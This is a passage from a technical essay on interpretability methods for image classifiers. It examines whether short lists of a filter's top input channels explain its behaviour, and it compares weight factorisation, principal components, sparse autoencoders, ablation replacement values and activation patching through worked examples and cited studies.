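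Top Impact uses absolute values, which probably makes the effect look more evenly spread across images than it is. Suppose that removing a channel changes the impact score by 0.1 on each of 100 images and by 0.001 on each of the other 49,900. The 100 images then account for only 17% of the total. But if the small changes are helpful or harmful at random, they nearly cancel, and their net effect is around 0.2, compared with 10 for the top images. Some of the remaining 98.5% in ResNet-50 could consist of small, random changes like these.

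A channel's lower activations can also have their own meaning. Oikarinen and Weng found a channel in the last group of layers that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower levels to dog-like animals. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) shows a unit that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels.

Top Impact measures a channel's effect on the network's answer, not on a particular later filter. But bad labels would also affect a top-k summary. If a later filter has a large weight on the channel labeled "snow", its summary will mention snow, even if most of that channel's contribution comes from moderate responses to dogs. Ranking channels by average contribution instead of weight would correct the channel's rank but not its label.

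Oikarinen and Weng propose describing each channel by a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its activations on all images. To test a description, they use it to predict the channel's activations, then replace the real activations in the network with the predictions. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as existing labels, but they are longer, so a summary with five input channels could need fifty concepts.

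### Grouping the weights

Many researchers would reply that channels are the wrong units. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has channels by storing each feature as a combination of channels. One channel then helps represent several features, so it looks polysemantic. A short list might explain a filter faithfully if its entries were the right combinations of channels.

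*Non-negative matrix factorisation* looks for such combinations in the weights themselves. It finds a few groups of input channels that approximately reproduce the weights when added in different amounts. *Visualizing Weights* applies it to the connections between six high-low frequency detectors and an earlier layer. Two groups account for much of the pattern, one containing channels for fine texture and the other channels for smooth areas. The detectors differ mainly in where they place each group. "Fine texture on one side, smooth on the other" therefore summarises the weights to many channels.

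The groups also need labels, which again come from their largest members. In the fine-texture group, the five channels shown have weights of 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55. In the smooth group, they run from 0.44 to 0.34. The fifth channel in the smooth group still has 77% of the weight of the first, so many more channels may have similar weights. The factorisation shortens the list of inputs, but someone still has to decide how many channels to look at in each group.

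*Visualizing Weights* describes several other drawbacks. For a boundary detector, the basic method puts detectors for fine-to-smooth and smooth-to-fine changes into one polysemantic group, which is hard to analyse. Each filter can also have its own groups, so explanations of different filters no longer combine into an explanation of the whole network.

A group's sum before the ReLU also doesn't determine its total output, because the ReLU acts on each channel separately. If two input channels have pre-activations of 5 and −5, the sum is 0 and the outputs are 5 and 0, which total 5. If both pre-activations are 0, the sum is still 0, but the total output is 0.

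Factorising weights also has the scale problem described in the third section. Rescaling a channel can change which groups best fit the weights, even when the network's output stays the same. The groups therefore describe the weights more directly than they describe what drives the filter.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis starts from activations instead. It finds the combination of channels that varies most across images, then the one that varies most among those at right angles to it, and so on. The resulting components are uncorrelated, which solves a problem with measuring the influence of individual channels. For a 1×1 filter with weights $w$, let $u_j$ be the components, each of length 1, and let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the activations along $u_j$. Then

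$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) = \sum_j (w \cdot u_j)^2 \lambda_j.$$

There are no cross terms, so each component has a definite share of the variance. In the third section's example, two channels have weights of 1 and −1, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their components are their shared rise and fall, with a variance of 1.9, and the difference between them, with a variance of 0.1. The filter's weight on the shared component is zero, so all of its output variance, $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, comes from the difference. A list of components would show this directly, while a list of channels would show two large weights but not the cancellation.

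But a component can account for a large share of the variance without meaning anything to a person. Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared several ways of finding meaningful combinations in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020). They first built 28 artificial edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase (which side of the edge is dark), so they knew what a good method should recover. Principal component analysis recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require its components to be at right angles, recovered all three. Non-negative factorisation of the activations recovered none, although factorising weights had worked well for the high-low frequency detectors.

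They then took activations from each of the first two layers of InceptionV1 on a million ImageNet images. Using 16 components, the independent method found all seven properties they expected, such as edge angle and red-green contrast. The principal components missed two in the first layer and one in the second.

This is weak evidence that components are better units than channels. The researchers took their list of expected properties from the Circuits group's study of individual neurons, so a method scored well if it found what people had already seen in the channels. They also judged by eye whether each component matched, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. The comparison shows that the choice of method matters even in the simplest layers, but it doesn't measure whether a few components reproduce a later filter's response.

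### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection. If $x$ is the list of channel activations at one position, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx b_0 + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a fixed combination of channels, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present. A penalty during training keeps most of the $f_i(x)$ at zero. There can be many more features than channels.

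Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five layers. The Circuits group had found one neuron in the second layer too mixed to categorise. Gorton's autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and textures. Another neuron, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton sampled images from ten activation ranges to avoid judging features only by the images that activated them most, which addresses part of the concern raised by Top Impact.

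The autoencoder also uncovered curve detectors that combine several neurons and fill some of the gaps between the known ones. Examining the layer one channel at a time wouldn't have revealed them.

The features an autoencoder finds depend on how it is trained. The Circuits group identified a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into a detector for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty, the third feature grew weaker and the two detectors grew stronger. This supports the idea that the neuron combines two curve detectors, but it also means that the number of functions an analyst finds may depend partly on the penalty.

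Another difficulty was that features in InceptionV1 can span branches, although Gorton had expected each to stay within one. In an autoencoder trained on the whole of one layer, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without a systematic test. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued this work with a version of the method intended to leave fewer features that never activate.

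None of this establishes that a short list of features is faithful for a later filter. Such a list is easy to construct. For a 1×1 filter with weights $w$ and bias $b$, substituting the autoencoder's approximation gives

$$Z = w \cdot x + b \approx (w \cdot b_0 + b) + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

The filter's weight on feature $i$ is $w \cdot d_i$. An analyst can rank these weights and name the largest, but the list has the same weaknesses as a list of channels. The autoencoder also introduces error because it reproduces the activations only approximately.

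### Interference weights

Having more features than channels creates a further problem. Suppose two channels hold three features, in the directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.7, 0.7).$$

A filter that detects only feature 1 would ideally have a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others. A weight of 1 on $d_1$ and 0 on $d_2$ requires $w = (1, 0)$, which gives feature 3 a weight of 0.7 whether or not it is relevant to the filter's function. This is an interference weight, a by-product of fitting many features into few channels.

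With a bias of −0.7, the filter behaves as follows:

| Features present, each at level 1 | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Feature 2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Feature 3 has the second-largest weight, so a top-2 list would include it, although it never turns the filter on by itself at this level. When it occurs with feature 1, it more than triples the output, and an explanation that leaves it out as interference will be wrong about those images. Its weight hardly matters if the two features almost never occur together, but the weight alone can't show how often they do.

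### Two tests in language models

Two studies of language models bear on whether better units exist, though they test only the general idea because their neurons have different inputs from image filters. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weight vector into directions without running the model on any text. Their program repeatedly rotates the vector towards a direction that gives a few vocabulary words extreme scores and most others scores near zero, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. After each search, it excludes the words it has found, so the next search has to find something else.

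Removing one direction from a neuron's input weights nearly eliminated the neuron's activation on texts that matched that direction and barely changed it on texts that matched other directions. This resembles the separate circuits for terriers and cylinders. However, some of the contrast results from the method, because the researchers matched each text to the direction that aligned most closely with the model's internal state for it. Removing a direction was therefore bound to affect its matching texts more than other texts.

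The completeness check tested whether the directions cover everything a neuron responds to. It sampled 100 of each neuron's 1,000 most activating texts. A language model received each text with five descriptions, one of the matching direction and four from other neurons, and had to pick the one that best explained the activation. It picked the right description 49% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and layer. Descriptions of autoencoder features scored 36% to 49%, and guessing would score 20%.

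The directions do better than autoencoder features, but 40% to 51% of even the strongest activations have no recognisable explanation. The 1,000 texts came from a collection of 2 million tokens, so the check covered roughly the top 0.05% of each neuron's activations. If the effects of these neurons are spread as widely as those of ResNet-50's channels, most of their effect comes from activations outside that range. A simpler method, which repeatedly took the words with the highest scores in the original weight vector, did no better than chance. This method is the closest counterpart here to a top-k summary, although its scores measure similarity to words rather than weights on the neuron's inputs.

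In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that neurons are bad units of explanation. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. For each kind of unit, they kept the units with the highest estimated effect on the choice, set the rest to their average values, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve the model's preference for the correct verb.

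Earlier comparisons often used a neuron layer's output after the network had mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a standard method of estimating effects, circuits of autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. A different method, which treats the network's non-linear steps as linear around each input, removed this difference, and about 200 neurons then gave near-perfect results.

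The apparent advantage of autoencoder features therefore came partly from where researchers measured the neurons and how they ranked them. The same could be true of channels in an image classifier, since a ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives individual channels a special status that arbitrary combinations lack. But the 200 neurons come from the whole network and account for one narrow grammatical choice, and the researchers ranked them by their effect on that choice, not by weight. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

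## Testing a summary by removing channels

Anyone who tests a top-k summary by ablation has to choose which units to ablate and what values to replace theirs with. Arora and colleagues tested their 200 neurons by holding all the others at their average values. They could instead have set the others to zero, or removed the 200 and left the others alone, but each experiment would have tested something different.

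### What to remove

An experimenter can remove the wheel channel from a car detector's input by cutting the kernel that joins them or by silencing the channel for the whole network. If the wheel channel is a direct input, both methods have the same effect on the car detector's response, because filters in the same layer don't feed one another. The experimenter tests the summary by measuring that response rather than the network's classification, since other filters use the wheel channel too.

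In InceptionV1, a bottleneck lies between an early curve detector and a later one, so no single kernel connects them. The experimenter therefore has to remove the early detector from the bottleneck's inputs. One advantage over multiplying the weights together is that the result includes the effect of the bottleneck's ReLU.

The experimenter then removes either the channels named in the summary, to test necessity, or all the others, to test sufficiency. Testing sufficiency usually means removing many more channels. If the summary names the top 5 of a filter's 200 input channels, the experimenter has to remove the other 195, and the value at which they are held can determine whether the filter fires at all.

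### What to put in a channel's place

A removed channel still needs some value, because the filter's sum has a term for it. There are four common choices:

| Replacement | What the test asks |
|---|---|
| Zero | What would the filter do if this channel never responded? |
| The channel's average | What would it do if the channel stayed at its usual level on every image? |
| The channel's value on a random image | What would it do if the channel varied as usual, but without regard to the image? |
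| The constant that gives the smallest error | How well could the filter do without information from this channel? |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that zero is an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Zero is less arbitrary for a channel that has passed through a ReLU, since the channel outputs zero wherever its pattern is absent. But some channels are hardly ever at zero, and a few hundred channels will almost never all be at zero together.

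Using the average requires a decision about space, since a channel is a map. If the experimenter puts the same average at every position, the map is flat. Kernel B in the first section has weights that add up to zero, so it contributes nothing on a flat map, and replacing its channel by the average gives the same pre-activation as replacing it by zero. Kernel C's weights add up to 4, so there the two replacements differ by four times the channel's average. A map from a random image keeps its edges and textures, and is therefore closer to what the kernel normally receives. (Activation patching also takes values from another image, but one that the experimenter picks for a purpose.)

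Away from the borders of the image, a flat map adds a fixed amount to the pre-activation, so holding 195 channels at constant values is the same as deleting them and changing the filter's bias. Zero ablation leaves the bias unchanged. Mean ablation corrects it in the same way that Ye and colleagues do when they delete a constant channel. The fourth method, optimal ablation, is equivalent to searching for the best bias. Mean ablation gives the best bias for squared error in the pre-activation, but the best bias can be different if the error is measured after the ReLU.

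### A filter with two inputs

Here is an invented filter that responds only when both of its input channels are active:

$$f = \max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - 1.2).$$

Each channel is at 1 on half of the images and at 0 on the rest, independently of the other. On images where both are at 1, the response is 0.8. Now replace $a_1$ and leave $a_2$ alone:

| Replacement for $a_1$ | Response where both channels were at 1 | Average squared error over all images |
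|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.16 |
| Average (0.5) | 0.3 | 0.085 |
| Value from a random image | 0.8 or 0, averaging 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Best constant (0.6) | 0.4 | 0.08 |

Zero ablation of either channel eliminates the response, so each looks wholly necessary. Removing one of the two channels leaves only the other, so neither is sufficient alone. When $a_1$ is replaced with its average, the second channel retains 38% of the response, and when $a_1$ is replaced with random values, it retains half. The share of the response credited to channel 2 alone therefore depends as much on the replacement as on the filter.

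If the mean and the replacements come from the same images, the average response under random replacement is at least as high as the response under mean ablation, because the ReLU removes the negative part of the variation and keeps the positive part. In this example, however, no single image gives the response of 0.4.

The error column also includes images where $a_2 = 1$ and $a_1 = 0$. The filter should not respond to these images, but mean ablation makes it respond at 0.3, and random replacement makes it respond at 0.8 half of the time. An experimenter who looks only at images that normally excite the filter would miss these false responses.

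Such an experimenter could also reach the opposite conclusion about necessity. On the images where both channels are at 1, the average of $a_1$ is 1, so replacing $a_1$ with that average changes nothing and the channel seems unnecessary. The best constant on these images is also 1, so optimal ablation gives the same result. Similarly, a wheel channel that is always active on photographs of cars could seem unnecessary for the car detector. The average has to include some images without wheels to show whether the filter needs wheels.

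### Lost information and false information

Replacing a component's value can do harm in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may create a combination of values that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model relied on the component.

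The paper's remedy is to choose the replacement that does the least harm. Write $M(x)$ for the model's normal output and $M(x, a)$ for its output when the component is held at $a$. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(M(X, a),\, M(X))\big],$$

where $L$ measures the difference between the two outputs and the average runs over the chosen inputs. No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its loss is an average of their losses, and an average can't be smaller than its smallest member. The paper therefore attributes any loss above this minimum to spoofing. In the two-input filter, random replacement gives twice the error of the best constant. By this reasoning, half of its error comes from putting $a_1$ at the wrong level rather than from losing information about it.

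The effect was large in GPT-2-small, a language model that the paper tested on choosing the right name in a sentence. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under random replacement and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. The paper also ranked components by importance under each method and compared the rankings with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on a nearly identical sentence with different names. The ranking from optimal ablation was the closest match, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and the ranking from zero ablation was the furthest, with 0.59.

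These figures may not carry over to a single filter. A language model has many later layers in which an unusual value can cause further errors, whereas a filter only adds its inputs and applies a cut-off. Replacing channels with constants can therefore distort its output only by shifting its threshold. Correcting the bias removes this shift, but it also helps the summary, because "windows above wheels" doesn't specify a bias. A sufficiency test that fits a bias to the data tests the named channels plus a number that the summary leaves out. That seems reasonable as long as the experimenter reports it.

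### Why separate removals don't add up

The effects of removing a filter's direct inputs add up exactly in the pre-activation, because it is a sum, but often not after the ReLU. In the two-input filter, setting either channel to zero lowers the response by 0.8, and setting both to zero also lowers it by 0.8, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

Inhibition produces the opposite error. Suppose that windows at the bottom and wheels at the top both inhibit a car detector:

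$$f = \max(0,\ 1 - b_1 - b_2).$$

When both channels are at 1, the filter's response is 0. Removing either channel leaves the response at 0, because the other is enough to suppress it, but removing both raises the response to 1. An experimenter who removed channels one at a time would conclude that neither matters on this image.

Both errors follow from the shape of the ReLU. When channels that excite a filter are removed one at a time, the effects add up to at least the effect of removing them together. For channels that inhibit the filter, the separate effects add up to at most the joint effect. Testing one channel at a time therefore tends to exaggerate excitation and can hide inhibition completely. A list of channels ranked this way could leave out the connections that make a car detector reject a jumble of car parts.

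The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, handles such interactions by averaging a channel's effect over every order of adding the channels. In the two-input filter, adding channel 1 first changes nothing, and adding it after channel 2 raises the response by 0.8. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Channel 2 has the same value, and the two add up to the full response. Each inhibiting channel in the other example has a value of −0.5. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes Neuron Shapley, which applies this method to networks. The survey says Neuron Shapley replaces neurons with zero, while *Optimal ablation for interpretability* lists it under mean ablation. With 200 channels there are far too many orders to try, so in practice one has to estimate the values from a sample of orders.

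*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets a stricter standard for calling something unimportant. It breaks a network's weights into parts, and the parts it counts as unimportant on a given input must be removable in any combination, completely or partially, without changing the output. The two inhibiting channels would fail this test because removing both changes the response. Two channels that contribute 5 and −5 to a firing filter would also fail, because removing either one, or half of one, changes the response. A summary that omitted this pair would pass an ordinary sufficiency test, since removing both changes nothing, even though each channel strongly affects the filter.

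In a whole network, redundancy can also hide excitatory causes, since several filters may do the same job. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed hidden units in pairs from a small fully connected network that recognises digits. Removing one pair caused errors on more than half of the digits in one class, all of which the network had classified correctly when either unit was removed alone. The study measured classification, so the result concerns the units' joint effect on the network's answer, not what activates them.

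In some networks, removing one component also causes others to change their behaviour and compensate. In language models, some attention heads (components that move information between words) serve as backups that matter mainly when another head fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well different methods find these backups in GPT-2-small. The score is the chance that a method ranks a backup head above one that isn't a backup, so guessing gives 0.5. Removing heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. A conditional method, which looks for effects that appear once other heads are disabled, scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

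A filter's direct inputs can't compensate for each other like this, because cutting one kernel leaves the values of the other input channels unchanged. This is a good reason to record the filter's own response, since later layers may compensate for the cut if the experiment measures the network's output instead.

### Removal experiments on image classifiers

Most published removal experiments on image classifiers measure the network's final output, but they are still useful for comparing ways to choose channels. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) gave an early example in *How Important Is a Neuron?* They introduced conductance, which measures how much of the pixel attribution from Integrated Gradients flows through a hidden unit, and tested it on InceptionV1, the car detector's architecture.

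For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance. They switched off each filter alone, by setting its bias to minus infinity, and recorded how far the score of the predicted class fell. They then repeated this with three other measures of importance. The correlations with the drop in score were:

| Measure of importance | Correlation with the effect of removal |
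|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence (averaged gradient alone) | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

A filter's activity gave almost no indication of what removing it would do, which supports the third section's point that a channel's level and its influence are different things. The ranking of the top two measures means less. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient, so the test favours gradient × activation. A score that approximates one kind of removal will naturally do well when that removal is the test, so ablation isn't a neutral way to compare scores.

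When filters were removed cumulatively, removing an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters was enough to change the predicted class, and no image needed more than 16. This suggests that the prediction depends on those few filters, but it doesn't show that a few filters alone can produce it. A small loss can also change the prediction if the second-best class had scored almost as high.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that removing any single unit left overall accuracy intact but significantly damaged accuracy on particular classes. If a removal cut accuracy from 80% to 40% on one of 1,000 equally common classes, overall accuracy would fall by 0.04 percentage points. Similarly, if one of a filter's input channels matters only for terriers, removing it will barely change the filter's average response over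 all images.

#### Removing channels in different orders

An experimenter can check a ranking by removing channels from the top down, from the bottom up and at random. If the ranking is informative, the top-down curve should fall fastest. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, did this for the last layer of a classifier. He used a method that turns each channel back into an image, and ranked the channels by how much of that image's energy fell on the tail of one Birman cat. He then applied the ranking to all the test images of Birmans, set channels to zero and recorded the average probability that the network gave to "Birman":

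| Channels removed | Highest-ranked first | Random order | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Somewhat surprisingly, the ranking carries over from one photograph to others of the same breed. But the experiment covers only one breed and one region of one reference image, and it ranks channels by spatial concentration rather than by weight. In the random column, the network is still fairly confident with 70% of the channels removed, so a moderately good result after heavy pruning is weak evidence for the method that chose the surviving channels. A top-k summary needs the same control, because ten random input channels might track a filter's response better than expected.

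Shu also kept small sets of last-layer channels and trained a new linear classifier on each set. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100 for two networks:

| Channels kept | ConvNeXt-Base | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.2% | 82.6% |
| The 2% with the most activation energy | 80.2% | 67.2% |
| A random 2% | 80.7% | 59.6% |
| 2% chosen for high variance and little overlap | 82.2% | 70.0% |

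Choosing the most active channels was slightly worse than chance in one network and clearly better in the other. The last method did best in both. At each step, it picks the channel with the most variation that the channels already picked don't predict. Strong channels often duplicate each other, which is a problem for any list that ranks channels separately, including a top-k summary.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found similar redundancy in ResNet-50. A classifier trained on a random 20% of the 2,048 units in the network's second-to-last layer came within 5% of the CIFAR-10 accuracy of one trained on the whole layer. The redundancy depended on the task. To keep nine-tenths of the accuracy, the researchers could discard 90% of the units on CIFAR-10 but only 20% on a set of flower photographs. Both studies trained new classifiers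 on the reduced sets, so their results, like the refitted weights in the fourth section, show what information the channels carry, not whether a filter with fixed weights could work without the rest.

#### Choosing channels by contribution

Melander and colleagues tested necessity and sufficiency with ResNet-50's original weights. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the channels' contributions to the network's top score and another on their activations. Each autoencoder produced groups of channels that tend to act together. For every ImageNet class, they found the best-matching group, then removed its most important channels in one test and kept only those channels in another. They compared accuracy on the target class with accuracy on a random other class.

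Groups based on contributions gave better results in both tests, and fewer channels had to be removed to stop the network recognising a class. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders but had little effect on other classes. Keeping only selected channels left a network that could recognise just the target class.

Contributions had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers calculated them from the network's output and then judged them by the same output. Still, results from a vision transformer, a network with a different design, suggest that the difference is real. In the deeper half of that network, removing the units that were most active for a class harmed other classes more than the class itself. Some of these units seem to work against the class that activates them. If channels can work against a filter in the same way, a researcher who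 labels the filter by its most active inputs could mistake inputs that inhibit it for inputs that activate it.

#### Scoring one connection at a time

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) come closest to testing what drives a filter. To score the connection from one channel to a channel in the next layer, they set the first to zero on a chosen image and measure how far the second's activation falls, counting any rise as zero. They also compare the sets of images that activate the two channels most, and keep a connection only if both the fall and the overlap between these sets are large enough. They build a circuit by following these connections forward from channels that are unusually active on the image.

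Measuring the fall takes activations into account and needs no arbitrary scale, so it improves on ranking by weight. But it has the weaknesses of removing channels one at a time. Each channel of the two-input filter would get the full 0.8. Inhibiting connections get no credit, even when they aren't redundant, because removing them causes a rise. The researchers acknowledge that testing every combination of channels would take too long.

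The overlap rule also discards connections with a strong effect if the two channels respond to different-looking images, on the grounds that such connections are spurious. But if silencing one channel lowers another's activation, the first does influence the second, though the connection may be hard to interpret. The rule therefore favours circuits that make sense to people over complete ones. In a survey of 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate, which is evidence that they are plausible, not that they are faithful to the network.

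ResNets have skip connections, which add each channel's value to the channel with the same number in the next block. One of the ResNet-50 circuits includes channel 861 in four successive blocks. Silencing channel 861 in one block would lower it in the next even if every kernel between them were zero. A high score for such a pair may therefore reflect the copied value rather than anything a filter computes.

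To test whole circuits, Kwon and colleagues again measured the class output. Over 100 ImageNet images, ResNet-50's average output score was 17.17. Silencing the channels in each image's circuits lowered it to 6.41. Silencing the same number of channels lowered it only to 16.12 when they were outside the circuits and to 15.66 when they were chosen at random. This comparison is probably too easy, because the circuits start from channels that are highly active on the image, while many of the channels in the other two groups may have been close to zero already. A control group of equally active channels would have shown how much the connections add.

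### How much the replacement changes the result

These image experiments don't compare different replacement values, so the evidence on how that choice affects results comes mainly from language models. When *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* repeated its test of the circuit for choosing names, using values from other sentences instead of averages, the circuit scored lower. The difference was statistically significant when the experimenters replaced whole units, but not when they replaced connections. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages, though few people would consider that number part of the definition of faithfulness.

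Mean ablation gave the higher score there, but it can never score higher than random replacement when the measure is a single filter's average response. The two results are compatible because the measures differ. A value from another sentence can push the model towards a particular wrong name, which lowers its preference for the right one, while an average is less likely to favour any name.

Rankings can be more stable than scores. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2-small into 24 groups of components and measured their importance for recalling facts. The same group ranked first whether the experimenters replaced its values with zeros, averages or values from another input, but the size of the effects varied. This is some evidence that the top of a ranking is stable, but whether a top-k summary is justified also depends on the size of the other channels' effects.

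For a filter's direct inputs, an experimenter can compare the replacements with little computation, using the contributions recorded in the experiment proposed in the fourth section. Zero ablation omits the removed channels' contributions, mean ablation substitutes their averages, optimal ablation searches for one best constant, and random replacement shuffles the contributions between images.

Shuffling can give all the removed channels values from the same random image or give each channel values from a different one. In the third section's example of 20 small channels that correlate at 0.5, using the same image preserves their combined variance of 8.4, while using different images reduces it to 0.8. Using different images would therefore make the removed channels look like a weak source of noise, although on real images they rise and fall together and largely determine what the filter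 does.

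## Testing a summary by substituting activations

Random replacement takes a channel's values from a random image, while in activation patching the experimenter chooses the image for what it contains. Activation patching can therefore test a channel's label as well as its importance. Someone who believes that a channel detects wheels should be able to predict what happens to the car detector when the experimenter replaces the channel's activations on a photograph of a house with its activations on a photograph of a car.

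### Patching one channel

Take the stricter of the two invented car detectors from the second section. Its window kernel has a weight of 2 in the upper position and −2 in the lower one, and its wheel kernel has the reverse. Add a bias of −3, so that windows above wheels give a pre-activation of 1, while either part alone gives −1. The image that supplies the activations is the donor, and the image that gets them is the receiver. The procedure is:

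1. Run the network on the donor and store the wheel channel's map.
2. Run it on the receiver and record the filter's response.
3. Write down the response expected after the substitution.
4. Run the receiver again with the donor's wheel map in place of its own, leaving the filter's other inputs alone, and compare the result with the prediction.

If the labels are right and each part that is present has an activation of 1, the predictions are:

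| Receiver | Source of the wheel channel | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| House (windows above, no wheels) | House | −1 | 0 |
| House | Car | 1 | 1 |
| House | Overturned car (wheels above) | −3 | 0 |
| Car | Car | 1 | 1 |
| Car | House | −1 | 0 |
| Car | Bicycle | 1 | 1 |

Putting the car's wheel activations into the house tests whether they are enough to turn on the filter when windows are already present. Putting the house's empty wheel map into the car tests whether the filter needs wheel activations. The overturned car distinguishes the two invented detectors, because the pre-activation of a detector with zero weights in the opposite positions would stay at −1. Both detectors output 0, so the experimenter has to record the pre-activation.

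For a direct input, the result follows from contributions that the experimenter may already have recorded. With $z_c(x)$ as the contribution of channel $c$ on image $x$, patching from donor $d$ into receiver $r$ gives

$$Z_{\text{patched}} = Z(r) - z_c(r) + z_c(d).$$

Since the addition is exact, a wrong prediction points to a mistake about when, where or how strongly the wheel channel responds. Real activations are not all 0 or 1, so the experimenter would estimate the usual contribution of a wheel from one set of photographs and use it to predict the results for another. A patched map puts the wheels where they were in the donor, and the filter can combine them with the house's windows only if the wheels are directly below them.

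### Why removal cannot check a label

Suppose the "wheel" channel actually responds to the dark shadow under a car. Setting it to zero on a photograph of a car lowers the pre-activation from 1 to −1, exactly as if it detected wheels. The experimenter would conclude that the car detector needs wheels. Patching the channel into the house from well-chosen donors separates the two possibilities:

| Donor | If the channel detects wheels | If it detects shadows |
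|---|---|---|
| Car on a sunny road | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel on a plain white background | 1 | −1 |
| Table casting a shadow | −1 | 1 |
| Plain white background | −1 | −1 |

Removing a channel's activations involves no prediction about what the channel responds to, so the result can't contradict the label. Substituting activations from a donor image does involve a prediction, but the test is useful only if the proposed label and its likely alternatives lead to different predictions for that image. The car on a sunny road isn't a useful donor because it would confirm either label.

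A channel can also carry information about wheels that the filter doesn't use. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, distinguish information that a system encodes from information that it uses, and argue that only intervening on the system can show which information it uses. They fitted two regression models that predict activity in a face-selective region of the human brain from one layer of AlexNet. The models predicted new data about equally well. For each model, they then silenced the 1% of units in that layer with the largest absolute regression weights and measured how much AlexNet's recognition of each of 1,000 categories declined. The two patterns of decline correlated at only 0.149. This shows that regression models that predict about equally well can give their largest weights to units with very different roles in recognition. It doesn't test top-k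 summaries, because the weights came from the regressions rather than from AlexNet.

### Editing the picture

An experimenter can also edit the image, for example by painting out a car's wheels or moving them to the roof. This keeps the rest of the picture the same, which is hard to do with two separate photographs. But an edit can affect every channel, so the filter's response tests the description of the filter without showing which inputs are responsible.

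The contributions can show that. If $x'$ is the edited version of $x$, the change in the pre-activation is

$$Z(x) - Z(x') = \sum_c \big(z_c(x) - z_c(x')\big).$$

Suppose painting the wheels out of a picture lowers the pre-activation by 3.5, and the wheel channel's contribution falls by 2. The remaining 1.5 must come from other channels, perhaps ones for shiny metal or dark curves. "Wheels" would then describe the filter well, even though the channel named "wheel" would account for only 57% of the effect. Patching the wheel channel's activations from the edited picture into the original would also lower the pre-activation by 2.

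Painting out the wheels may introduce artifacts, such as a blurred patch or a hard edge. Painting out an equally large piece of the door in the same way would help separate the effect of these artifacts from the effect of losing the wheels.

### Patching along one connection

The wheel channel feeds many filters besides the car detector, so patching the channel and measuring the score for "sports car" gives the combined effect of all of them. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced for a language model, isolates the effect of one route. Here, the experimenter would compute the car detector's response with the donor's wheel map in place of the original. In another run, they would insert that response, keep every other filter in that layer at its original value, and recompute the later layers. If the experimenter measures only the car detector's own response, patching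 the whole wheel channel gives the same result as patching only its connection to the car detector.

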